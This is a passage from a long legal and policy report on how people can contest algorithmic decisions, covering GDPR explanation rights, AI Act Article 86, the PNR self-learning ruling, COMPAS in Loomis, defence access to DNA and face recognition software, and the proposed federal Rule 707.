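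Outsiders also have a role in checking reliability. Hackstadt describes a 2021 investigation of Epic's commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model performed worse than the company claimed, and it relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. *Transparency As Design Publicity* proposes that the makers of a system explain its goal, how well it achieves it and how they measured this. If such an explanation of the court tool broke results down by group, it could reveal poor performance for young homeless people. The defendant still would not learn from it that the court had moved her hearing.

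### Whether human decisions are any clearer

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues object that critics hold AI to a higher standard than people could meet. Human decisions often depend on intuition, and the reasons people give afterwards may not be the ones they acted on. Zerilli and colleagues argue that an explanation of an AI decision should resemble the explanations people give one another, which cite beliefs and aims instead of the underlying mechanism.

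There is good evidence that people misreport their own reasons. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice, and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. People also misjudge how well they understand others. The science writer Emma Young (2022) reports Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues' view that people demand more explanation from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions.

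Peters accepts this evidence but thinks it is incomplete, because people who give a reason often adjust their later behaviour to fit it. A judge who says she detains people for missing court dates has some motive to treat the next defendant the same way, which makes her more predictable. A program that produces explanations for a separate model does not make the model conform to them. Peters claims only that people's adjustment to their stated reasons sometimes makes their decisions more transparent, and it doesn't guarantee that the original reason was true.

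A judge's stated reason can help a defendant contest a decision even if it was not the judge's real motive. If a judge writes that she detained the defendant because of a missed court date, the defendant can prove that the court had moved the hearing. The written justification then fails, and an appeal court does not have to discover what the judge was thinking. The defendant's lawyer may also be able to question a witness or ask the judge to address a fact she overlooked. Asking a language model for its reasons does not help a person contest a decision in the same way, because the model may list different reasons each time.

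An institution could help people contest a decision by adopting an explanation as its own. A hospital might state that it refused a treatment because of a particular test result, and agree to reconsider if that result proved wrong. The patient could then rely on the statement even if the model had based its output on something else. But the hospital might also use a respectable reason to cover an unlawful one, so the promise would not replace tests for bias.

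Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if AI is as transparent as people are, it doesn't follow that the same standard should apply to both. He argues that human opacity is fairly stable and similar from person to person, while AI systems change quickly, have different goals and learn from different data. They could discriminate in ways nobody has learned to look for. Hill gives no measurements for this contrast, and human judges also vary. His argument is stronger for self-modifying systems, because years of experience with one version may be a poor guide to the next.

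### What patients and defendants could ask for

Ploug and Holm propose that explanations of AI diagnoses should give patients what they need for "effective contestability". They list 13 pieces of information, in four groups:

- *Data:* the types of personal data the system used and where they came from.
- *Bias:* the data used for training, who labelled them, and what tests for bias took place.
- *Performance:* how accurate the system is, how testers measured this, the key inputs behind the diagnosis, the alternatives and their probabilities, and what would lead to a reconsideration.
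- *Division of labour:* what the AI did, what health professionals did, and who is responsible.

A hospital would always have to tell patients that it had used AI advice, but would provide the rest of the information only to those who contested the advice. If the general information suggested a relevant bias, a patient could also have her own case investigated. Ploug and Holm argue that these requirements would not reduce accuracy, because the developer would not have to make the whole calculation readable. Hospitals would still have to pay for collecting the information and training staff to explain it.

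Most of the list consists of ordinary records and test results, but "the key inputs behind the diagnosis" are harder to identify. The tests of attribution methods and language models showed that a system can name a plausible set of inputs that leaves out what influenced the answer. Rerunning the system would give better evidence of whether a suspected input mattered. The list also omits the software's version, code and logs, so it gives little help to a patient who suspects a fault. Ploug and Holm think that self-modifying systems would not change the basic requirements, because a hospital could report how the system performed when first introduced and when last tested. But that report could mislead a patient whose diagnosis came from a version created after the last test.

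Courts may need stronger requirements than hospitals. Medical decisions are supposed to serve the patient's interests, while a court has to weigh the defendant's interests against those of society. A defendant therefore has less reason than a patient to assume that the people using the tool are on her side.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) focus more on procedure and propose an individual right to contest AI decisions. They base it on *due process*, the legal principle that people should have notice and a fair chance to be heard when an authority makes a serious decision about them. They found that American proposals relied mostly on system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments, and they want an individual right in addition. Their models include existing procedures for disputing credit card charges and for removing online material over copyright, which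 show that private companies can handle large numbers of complaints.

Such a procedure would help a defendant who knew about the moved hearing but had nobody to tell. It could still fail if the reviewer simply trusted the machine. Kaminski and Urban warn that this overconfidence can create a bias against challenges, and that people cannot contest a decision without adequate notice of it. Hearings also cost money, which could reduce the savings that attracted an organisation to AI.

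Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors that affect many others. But a defendant usually cannot obtain the records of everyone else the tool has scored, so she may be unable to prove that it is unreliable for her group. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* recommends recognising group rights to contest AI systems. An organisation representing homeless defendants could then ask for the validation results and pay for one expert, so that each defendant doesn't have to find her own.

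### Which grounds require a look inside

A person does not need to see inside the model to correct a wrong fact, measure the model's reliability for a group, or find out whether a judge reviewed the case. The model's complexity does not excuse an operator from providing the necessary records, because somebody can save the input to even the largest neural network. Contesting a decision on these grounds still requires the operator's cooperation, since the operator usually holds the records and controls who may rerun the model.

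A defendant who suspects that a model used an unlawful factor can sometimes test this without examining the model's internals. If she thinks her address counted against her, rerunning the model with a different address can show whether the result changes. If the model may have inferred her homelessness from other facts, comparing results for homeless and housed defendants can provide evidence of an effect, but someone may have to examine the internals to find how it arises. That examination might fail if the model is a large neural network.

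To find a software fault, someone normally has to inspect the code, settings and logs of the version that ran. Tests run without that access can show that a program breaks its specification, but they may not locate the fault. A problem in a neural network's weights is much harder to identify than a mistyped cut-off in readable code.

The defendant should ask for the input record first, because it could reveal the mistake about the hearing and costs the court very little to copy.

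## The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives most people in the EU a legal right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to know whether the organisation makes automated decisions about them and, if so, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

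Article 22, which defines the decisions in question, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person reach a human, give their point of view and contest the decision.

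### Whether the GDPR contained the right at all

Recital 71, in the law's preamble, includes an explanation of the decision among the safeguards a person should have, though neither article uses the word "explanation". Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they don't create rights by themselves.

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of a particular decision. In their view, Article 15 covered only how a system works in general, partly because the phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to decisions not yet made. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that information is "meaningful" only if it helps a person use their rights, including the right to contest. They also thought a good account of the system would often explain the individual result.

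For the invented court tool, this difference hardly matters. Anyone who has the formula and the defendant's three facts can work out her 70 points. If the tool were a neural network, she would learn almost nothing about her own result from a general description of how it works.

### When a score counts as a decision

The word "solely" in Article 22 also let companies argue that the article did not apply to them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a score, and a bank then refused her a loan. She asked how the agency had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the weightings as a trade secret, and argued that the bank, not the agency, had made the decision.

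The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. Otherwise, only the lender would owe the applicant an explanation, which only the agency could give.

The ruling leaves room for argument about how strong the reliance must be and which refusals are significant. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach GDPR* (2025) reports a pending Austrian case, C-568/25, about a shop that automatically withheld options such as payment in instalments from customers because of their credit ratings. The Court has to decide whether this is an automated decision under the GDPR.

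### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading case on what an explanation must contain began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told her.

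In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled for CK, and its decision became final. But the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused because it considered that the agency had done enough, although the agency had supplied nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the agency owed her. The Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won.

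The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that showed very good credit. That was hard to reconcile with the refusal of a €10 contract. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed at least:

- the data the agency had processed about her, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
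- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It began with the word "meaningful", which differs in sense across the GDPR's official languages. The Dutch version suggests that the information should be useful, the Polish that it should be important, and the German and English that it should be intelligible and of some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They then considered why the information is provided, which is mainly to let people contest a decision, and concluded that Article 15 gives those people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result.

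CK could therefore require the agency to explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the agency used. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court adds that she should also understand how the agency used them. The agency must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

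The judges suggested, as one possible method, telling a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. The method is not compulsory, and the Vienna court has to decide whether it would be clear enough in CK's case. The ruling also does not establish that a counterfactual would be sufficient by itself. A clear counterfactual can still reveal little about the procedure that produced the result.

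The word "actually" matters most for opaque models. If the agency had used one calculation to rate CK for the phone company and another to produce the score it showed her, it had to explain the difference. The Court of Justice of the EU thus requires something like faithfulness, though it does not use the term. It did not clearly give CK a way to test whether an explanation is faithful. The Vienna court had asked whether information is meaningful only if the recipient can verify that the decision was based on it. The Court of Justice answered that CK can check her personal data under the general right of access, but it did not grant her a separate right to check the explanation.

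### The standard applied to the invented score

A criminal court's risk score would normally fall under a different EU law, but it is useful to suppose that the GDPR applied to the invented defendant. She scored 70 under version 1. An explanation along these lines would probably satisfy the ruling:

> The tool used three facts: you had missed a court date, you were under 25 and you had no fixed address. It starts everyone at 10 points. You received 20 for the missed date, 10 for your age, 10 for having no fixed address, and another 20 for having both a missed date and no fixed address. A score of 50 or more is high risk. With a fixed address, you would have scored 40. With no missed date, you would have scored 30. If you had been 25 or over, you would have scored 60, which is still high risk.

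The bare formula, though simple, would be a weaker answer because it means nothing to someone who doesn't know what the letters stand for. The clerk's explanation, that the defendant was high risk because she was young and had missed a court date, would fail because it leaves out her address.

An accurate account of version 2 would also fail, because the vendor did not apply version 2 in March. A vendor that has overwritten the March formula will struggle to explain the procedure it applied. Vendors therefore have a practical reason to keep each version, although the ruling does not mention software versions or require organisations to keep old ones.

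Shapley values would be concise but doubtful, because they divide the joint 20 points in a way the tool did not. With a large neural network, the vendor may have nothing better than attribution scores and reruns. No one can yet say whether a national court would accept these as a description of the principles actually applied. A language model's own account of its reasons would be even harder to defend unless someone had tested it.

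The GDPR supports some grounds of challenge better than others. The general right of access covers the first ground, a wrong fact, and the ruling helps a person who suspects an unlawful factor. Article 22 lets her ask for human intervention in many cases. But the explanation the Court described would not include error rates for people like her. The expert's list of other people's scores might have helped her look for inconsistencies, but it would not have shown which of those people later failed to pay.

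### When the company claims a trade secret

Austrian law at the time generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a country cannot decide in advance how every conflict between access and secrecy should end. A company that claims a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data.

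This would have considerably helped someone in Loomis's position, because a judge could have examined the scoring method even if the defendant could not. It also offers a way to check an explanation against the calculation. But the person may still receive only part of the material, and judges may need an expert to understand the rest. *Non-discrimination law, the GDPR, the AI act* (2025), a paper on access to evidence in discrimination cases, cautions that European law makes access to this information conditional, often on strict procedural requirements.

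### The AI Act's version

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives a person a separate right to ask the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

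Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, some police risk assessments, and systems that help courts apply the law. Article 86 does not cover Annex III systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply. It also does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, including much diagnostic software, since those fall under a different annex.

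The right is broader than the GDPR's in that the decision need not be solely automated, so it could cover a judge who reads a risk score and then decides for herself. But it appears to require less explanation of the model. A deployer might answer that an official consulted a score, gave it considerable weight and refused the application because of previous debts. That would explain the role of the system and the main elements of the decision, but not how the model produced the score.

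Article 86 is probably not enforceable yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and a law firm's guide, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, says this year's amendments left that date in place. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), does not change Article 86 or expressly postpone it. But it postpones the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Until then, a deployer can argue that no system is legally "high-risk" for the purposes of Article 86.

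Another amendment strengthens that argument. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before those rules begin, the Act generally applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This includes every high-risk system in use today. The most natural reading is that Article 86 is formally in force but gives people little or nothing to enforce before December 2027, although no court has confirmed this. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A self-modifying system could lose the exemption sooner if, after the rules began, it rewrote enough of itself to count as a significant change in design.

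People may also not ask for an explanation because they don't know that AI was involved in a decision about them. The Act requires deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or help make such a decision, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records a grace period for that duty too.

### Early cases on Article 86

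Litigants have already invoked Article 86 without waiting for the new dates. In case C-806/24, a Bulgarian phone company sued a customer for unpaid bills, and he argued that its automatic calculation of the fees came under Article 86. The Sofia District Court sent the EU's judges 17 questions, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). The first question, in the Court of Justice of the EU's *YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), is whether Article 86 entitles a consumer to know how, and from what parameters, a company generated his invoices. Ordinary billing software does not obviously fit Annex III, so the customer would face difficulties even if the dates were not a problem.

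According to EU Law Radar, a court in another case, C-245/25, has asked whether an expert can satisfy the right to an explanation by using professional skill and experience to verify an AI system's result. This question could matter more to patients and defendants, because if the answer is yes, a person might be assured that the result was right and still not know what produced it.

Smith (2026) wrote in May, in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, that neither case could succeed under Article 86 yet. The Court of Justice has already dismissed another reference from Sofia, also in a case brought by the phone company, as manifestly inadmissible because the Bulgarian court had not supplied enough information. The Court therefore did not answer the questions (notice of the order, Court of Justice of the EU, *YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

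### Whether Article 22 will change

Article 22 of the GDPR has not changed, but it might. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a separate package on data law. The new text would have listed the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and made clear that an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

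National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have resisted that plan. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early Council compromise appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* describes changes to several parts of the GDPR under that position, but none to its rules on automated decisions. Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has its own position, so the Commission's wording could still return.

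The Council's position does affect requests for access. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that an organisation could treat a request as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention", for example where someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. A single request from a person who wants to contest a refusal should not count as excessive.

### Self-learning systems and air passengers

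The Court of Justice has dealt most directly with self-modifying systems in a case about air travel. An EU directive on passenger name records requires countries to process airline data on travellers to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* describes how the scheme covers all air passengers and uses algorithms to determine "risk profiles". The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the scheme, and the Court ruled in June 2022 (case C-817/19).

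The directive allows the authorities to compare passengers against "pre-determined" criteria. The judges held that this excludes self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention and review. Suppose the invented court tool were screening passengers and raised its own multiplier for a missed court date from 20 to 30 overnight. Its criteria would no longer be pre-determined, even though it still used the same three facts. The change would be easier to defend if an official had reviewed and approved it before use.

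The judges also objected to the opacity of self-learning systems, which they noted may deprive people of the effective judicial protection guaranteed by Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the officer who reviews the match cannot check it properly, and the passenger will find it hard to show that the result was discriminatory. *The grand gala of PNR litigations*, a case note, also warns that automated screening can build assumptions about personal characteristics into the system while weakening people's remedies.

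This second objection applies to more systems than the first, because a neural network whose weights never change could still be too opaque for a passenger to challenge. But the Court was interpreting the wording of one directive and did not forbid opaque or self-learning systems in general.

Under the ruling, the authorities need not reveal the criteria to a passenger at first, but they must let her understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If she does, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them, and she must be able to do the same unless state security is at stake.

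### Police and criminal courts

The Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR when police, prosecutors or criminal courts process data to investigate or prosecute crimes or to carry out sentences. Article 11 of the directive requires countries to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect her, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards. Those safeguards must include the right to human intervention. The article also prohibits profiling that discriminates against people on the basis of sensitive data, such as data about their health or ethnic origin.

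The directive is weaker than the GDPR for someone seeking reasons. Article 11 does not mention a right to contest the decision, although the directive's preamble refers both to that and to an explanation. The directive's right of access also lacks the words "meaningful information about the logic involved", on which CK's case depended. Article 11 also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a judge normally makes the final decision. A defendant could borrow the argument from the SCHUFA case and claim that the judge drew strongly on the score. But that case interpreted the GDPR, and the argument would be hard to make if the judge said, as Loomis's did, that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

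Authorities can also restrict direct access to police data, and a person may then have to ask the data protection authority to check the data for her. Schröder's *Effective judicial remedy against the competent supervisory authority under the law enforcement directive* discusses C-333/22, a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that she must be able to challenge the outcome of that check in court. If the data are in a criminal case file, countries may apply their own procedural rules to her request. A defendant's access to the score and its inputs may therefore depend more on criminal procedure than on data protection law.

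## What defendants can demand

In the United States, too, what a defendant can learn about software depends mainly on criminal procedure, but also on what the software was for. A risk score like Loomis's helps a judge decide on bail or a sentence, while other programs help prove who committed the crime, for example by linking DNA on a weapon to a suspect. Defendants have stronger rights when software helps prove guilt, because strict rules of evidence apply at trial but mostly not at bail or sentencing hearings.

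### Rights at trial and at sentencing

Due process, the right to notice and a fair hearing, covers both stages. At sentencing, it also bars judges from relying on materially false information, as the US Supreme Court held in *Townsend v. Burke* in 1948.

The *right of confrontation* lets a defendant question the witnesses against her in front of the jury, including those from forensic laboratories. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal courts' evidence rules, describes a 2024 Supreme Court case about a positive drug test. The Court held that an expert could not simply pass on to the jury what an absent analyst had reported. Nobody can cross-examine a program, so lawyers argue about which person has to answer for it. American courts generally do not apply the right of confrontation at sentencing, so Loomis could not insist on questioning the people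 who built COMPAS.

The third right comes from *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court case. Prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that favours the defendant and could affect the verdict or the punishment, including evidence that only the police have. If a police laboratory knew that its program often made errors on samples like the defendant's, the prosecutor would have to tell the defence. A private vendor's bug reports are a harder case, because the prosecutor may never have seen them.

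### Loomis's challenge to his score

Loomis could read his COMPAS answers but could not see how the tool weighted them or whom it compared him with. He argued that this secrecy stopped him from checking whether his sentence rested on accurate information. He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS should not have taken his sex into account.

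The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in 2016. It reasoned that the score came from public records and Loomis's own answers, which he could check and correct. It thought including sex made the predictions more accurate, and it found no sign that the sentencing judge had relied on Loomis's sex. It also considered the sentence individual enough because the judge had other reasons for it.

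The reply about accuracy covers only wrong facts. Checking the answers would not reveal a software fault, such as a mistyped cut-off.

The court did restrict how Wisconsin judges may use such scores. They may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether she can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also give reasons that support the sentence without the score. Any pre-sentence report that includes a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

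- the developer treats the weighting of the factors as a trade secret
- the score describes groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk person
- the tool compares people with a national sample, and nobody had finished checking it on Wisconsin's population
- some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- users must keep monitoring and adjusting it as populations change

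A 2017 Harvard Law Review comment doubted that these warnings would work, because they call for caution without specifying how far a judge should discount the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers.

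The requirement for independent reasons also makes a score hard to challenge on appeal. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. If that was true, the score did no harm. The judge may have underestimated the score's influence on him, but Loomis had no way to test that. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017.

### Scores after Loomis

Other states have allowed risk scores at sentencing, though some have required more disclosure. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas trial judge used a risk assessment to set the terms of a man's probation but let him see only a summary of the result. The Kansas Court of Appeals held that this violated due process, because he could not challenge answers he had not seen. The ruling protects the first ground of challenge, a wrong fact, but does not extend to challenges to how the score is calculated.

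Idaho went further in 2019 with a law on tools that help courts make decisions before trial. The builder must open the documents and data behind the tool to public inspection. A defendant may review every calculation that led to her own score, and the builder can't withhold those calculations as trade secrets. The law does not cover scores used at sentencing.

Some developers publish their formulas anyway. The Public Safety Assessment, which courts in several states use before trial, has nine factors, and anybody can look up the points for each. A lawyer can therefore check the sum and argue about the factors, although publication does not show that the points are fair or accurate. COMPAS was no more accurate than short, readable rules in the comparisons on Florida data, so courts would probably lose little accuracy by insisting on a formula like the Public Safety Assessment's.

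### What reviewers found in New York's DNA software

A crime-scene sample often contains the DNA of several people, some of it so faint that genetic markers go missing and stray ones appear. *Probabilistic genotyping* software calculates how well such a sample fits two competing explanations. The result is a *likelihood ratio*:

LR = P(E | the defendant contributed) / P(E | a stranger contributed instead)

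E is the laboratory's measurements, and P is the probability of seeing them if the explanation after the bar is true. A ratio of 1,000 means the measurements are 1,000 times as probable if the defendant contributed as if she didn't. It doesn't mean the odds are 1,000 to 1 that she did. Suppose the other evidence leaves her and 10,000 other people equally likely to be the source. Her odds of being the source were 1 to 10,000 before the test, and multiplying by 1,000 raises them to only 1 to 10.

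Laboratories cannot check a program's ratio against a known correct value, because the ratio depends on assumptions such as how many people contributed to the sample and how often markers go missing. Developers can test the program on mixtures from known donors and see whether the right people get high ratios, but an error that shifts some results may go unnoticed. This is one reason defence lawyers ask for the code.

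New York City's medical examiner used its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, in more than 1,300 criminal cases. For over five years, the office refused to let defence experts review the code, even if a court ordered them to keep it secret. In 2016, Valerie Caproni, a federal judge in Manhattan, ordered the office to hand it over in the case of Kevin Johnson. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function the office had not disclosed, which dropped a location in the genome from the calculation when the variants there together made up at least 97% of those in the population. The dropped data might have favoured the defendant.

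Jeanna Matthews and colleagues, including Adams, later measured the effect in *The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (2019). They tested 439 of the office's own validation samples and found that 104 triggered the function. The change pushed results towards including people whose DNA was not in a sample. The office defended the program's accuracy, and replaced the program with a commercial one in 2017.

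The state had approved the program before the office added this function, so the approval applied to a version that was no longer running. People made this single undocumented edit, but a system that rewrites itself could make many. A reviewer would need the code from the day of the test as well as the approved version.

### Two courts on access to TrueAllele

The best-known American rulings on access to code concern TrueAllele, a commercial genotyping program made by Cybergenetics. In New Jersey, prosecutors relied on it to link Corey Pickett to a murder. His lawyers wanted to inspect the code before the hearing on whether the results were reliable enough for the jury. Cybergenetics offered to let an expert read the code on a company computer and take notes by hand, provided the expert accepted liability of $1 million if the code leaked. The company's founder, Mark Perlin, said that reading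 all 170,000 lines, at ten lines an hour, would take eight and a half years.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ruled that the defence could have the code under a suitable protective order. A defendant first has to show a *particularised need*, a specific reason the material would help her case. The ruling also covered testing records, bug reports and change logs, which may be more useful than the code itself. An expert can use a change log to find the few hundred lines edited after validation, which makes Perlin's estimate less of an obstacle.

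New York's highest court, by contrast, ruled against the defendant in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). A jury had convicted John Wakefield of murder after TrueAllele linked him to DNA on the cord used to strangle the victim. He argued that he should have been given the code, and that it was in effect a witness against him. The court rejected both arguments because Perlin had testified and Wakefield's lawyers had been able to question him, and because, in the majority's view, the validation studies showed that the program was reliable. Judge Jenny Rivera, who agreed only with the result, objected that too much of the validation had come from people with a stake in the program.

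The courts disagreed about how much validation can prove. The Wakefield judges had a point, because a long record of correct answers on known mixtures is better evidence of accuracy than an expert's impression of the code. But the Forensic Statistical Tool had also been validated and approved, and Adams found its undisclosed function only by reading the code. The New Jersey ruling deals better with that problem, particularly for software that changes often. Each ruling binds courts only in its own state, so the same defendant could receive the code in New Jersey and be refused it in New York.

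### Trade secrets

Companies argue that they invested in the software on the understanding that competitors could not copy it. A defence expert who has read the code cannot unlearn it and may later work for a rival. If courts ordered disclosure in every case, some companies might stop selling to police laboratories. The companies also argue that anyone who doubts the software can test it without reading the code, as scientists do with other instruments.

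The usual reply to a trade-secret objection is a *protective order*. A judge can limit access to named experts, forbid copying, seal the relevant part of the hearing and punish anybody who breaks the terms. Courts already do this in commercial lawsuits between direct competitors, who have far more reason than a defendant to steal a formula. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the law professor Rebecca Wexler argues that courts should not recognise a special right to withhold trade secrets in criminal cases, because ordinary protective orders are enough.

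Her argument is persuasive for access before trial, but a protective order may prevent an expert who finds a fault from warning other defendants whose cases relied on the same program. In New York, Caproni lifted the secrecy order in 2017 at the request of ProPublica, which then published the code for anyone to study.

The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, introduced in Congress in 2019, 2021 and 2024, would stop companies from using trade secrecy to keep forensic software from the defence in federal criminal cases. It would also require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards for testing such software. All three versions of the bill lapsed.

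### A face match that led to a suspect

Software can also point police towards a suspect without becoming evidence at trial. After an armed robbery in New Jersey in 2019, detectives sent surveillance footage to the New York Police Department. An analyst there ran face recognition software on a still image from the footage and offered Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him out from a set of photographs. The prosecution could present the witnesses to a jury without mentioning the software.

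In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the same New Jersey appeal court held that the defence was entitled to information about the search. Arteaga's lawyers had asked about the program, its error rates, any edits to the image, the analyst's qualifications and the database. The judges relied on *Brady*, because weaknesses in the match could help the defence undermine the witnesses' identifications, criticise the investigation and suggest that someone else was guilty.

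The size of the database matters. Suppose that a program compares an image with a million photographs and flags one innocent person in 100,000. It will flag about ten innocent people on average, even if the robber is not in the database. If a witness then identifies one of them from a photograph, her identification supports the match less than it seems to, because the program chose that person for resembling the robber. The defence can make this argument only if it knows that the search took place and who else the program flagged.

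### Reading code when the behaviour is in the weights

An expert who reads a face recognition program's code could find out which image the analyst submitted, how the program cropped it, and how similar two faces had to be for the program to report a match. She could also spot a mistyped threshold or a step that discarded blurred images without warning. But the similarity score comes from a neural network's weights, so she could not learn from the code why the program rated Arteaga's face as similar to the robber's, or whether it makes more mistakes with faces like his.

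To test a facial recognition match, the defence's expert needs to run the version of the program that produced it. She could change the lighting or crop the image differently and see whether the defendant stays on the list of candidates. She could also measure the program's errors on a large set of faces of people similar to him in age, sex and skin colour. Neither test requires anyone to explain how the network works. A court that lets the defence read the code but not run the program may therefore be withholding the more useful kind of access.

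DNA programs such as TrueAllele are different because people wrote their statistical rules in code. An expert can compare those rules with the published method, which is how Adams found the missing data. Whether a defendant should fight hardest for the code or for testing depends on where the program's behaviour comes from.

### The proposed federal rule on AI evidence

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that the expert's methods are reliable. The party might avoid this requirement by presenting a program's output without an expert, perhaps through a technician who, in the words of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, only "pressed the button". The committee, of which Caproni is now a member, drafted Rule 707 to close this gap.

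Its revised draft from May 2026 would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert and that output would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The party would have to give notice and prove that the output rests on sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied to the case. Proving this would normally require an expert, but in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. In its explanatory note, the committee advises judges to consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether the output is reproducible.

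The note also discusses systems that nobody can explain "because the machine has developed the ability to program itself". In most such cases, a judge should find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party could succeed, however, by having an expert describe the training and prove a low error rate, for instance through validation studies. This resembles Durán and Jongsma's view that doctors can trust a reliable system without seeing inside it. But if the system has kept rewriting itself, the studies help only when they tested the version that produced the evidence.

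The Justice Department and criminal defence lawyers rarely agree, but both have objected to the proposal. The Justice Department opposed it because it thinks existing rules are enough, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The defence lawyers' national association, NACDL (2026), warned that despite the protection the proposal offers, the version published for comment could lock outdated ideas about technology into state and federal rules for years. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports worries that the proposal would cover routine evidence such as location data, and that poorer litigants could not afford the necessary experts. On the other side, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI output without experts, especially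 in criminal cases.

In May 2026, the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now and to consult technology experts first. It heard from them in Boston on 15 October, where the experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). On 3 November, Overley reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's wider AI project. Utah, however, has had a state Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence in force since 6 March, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

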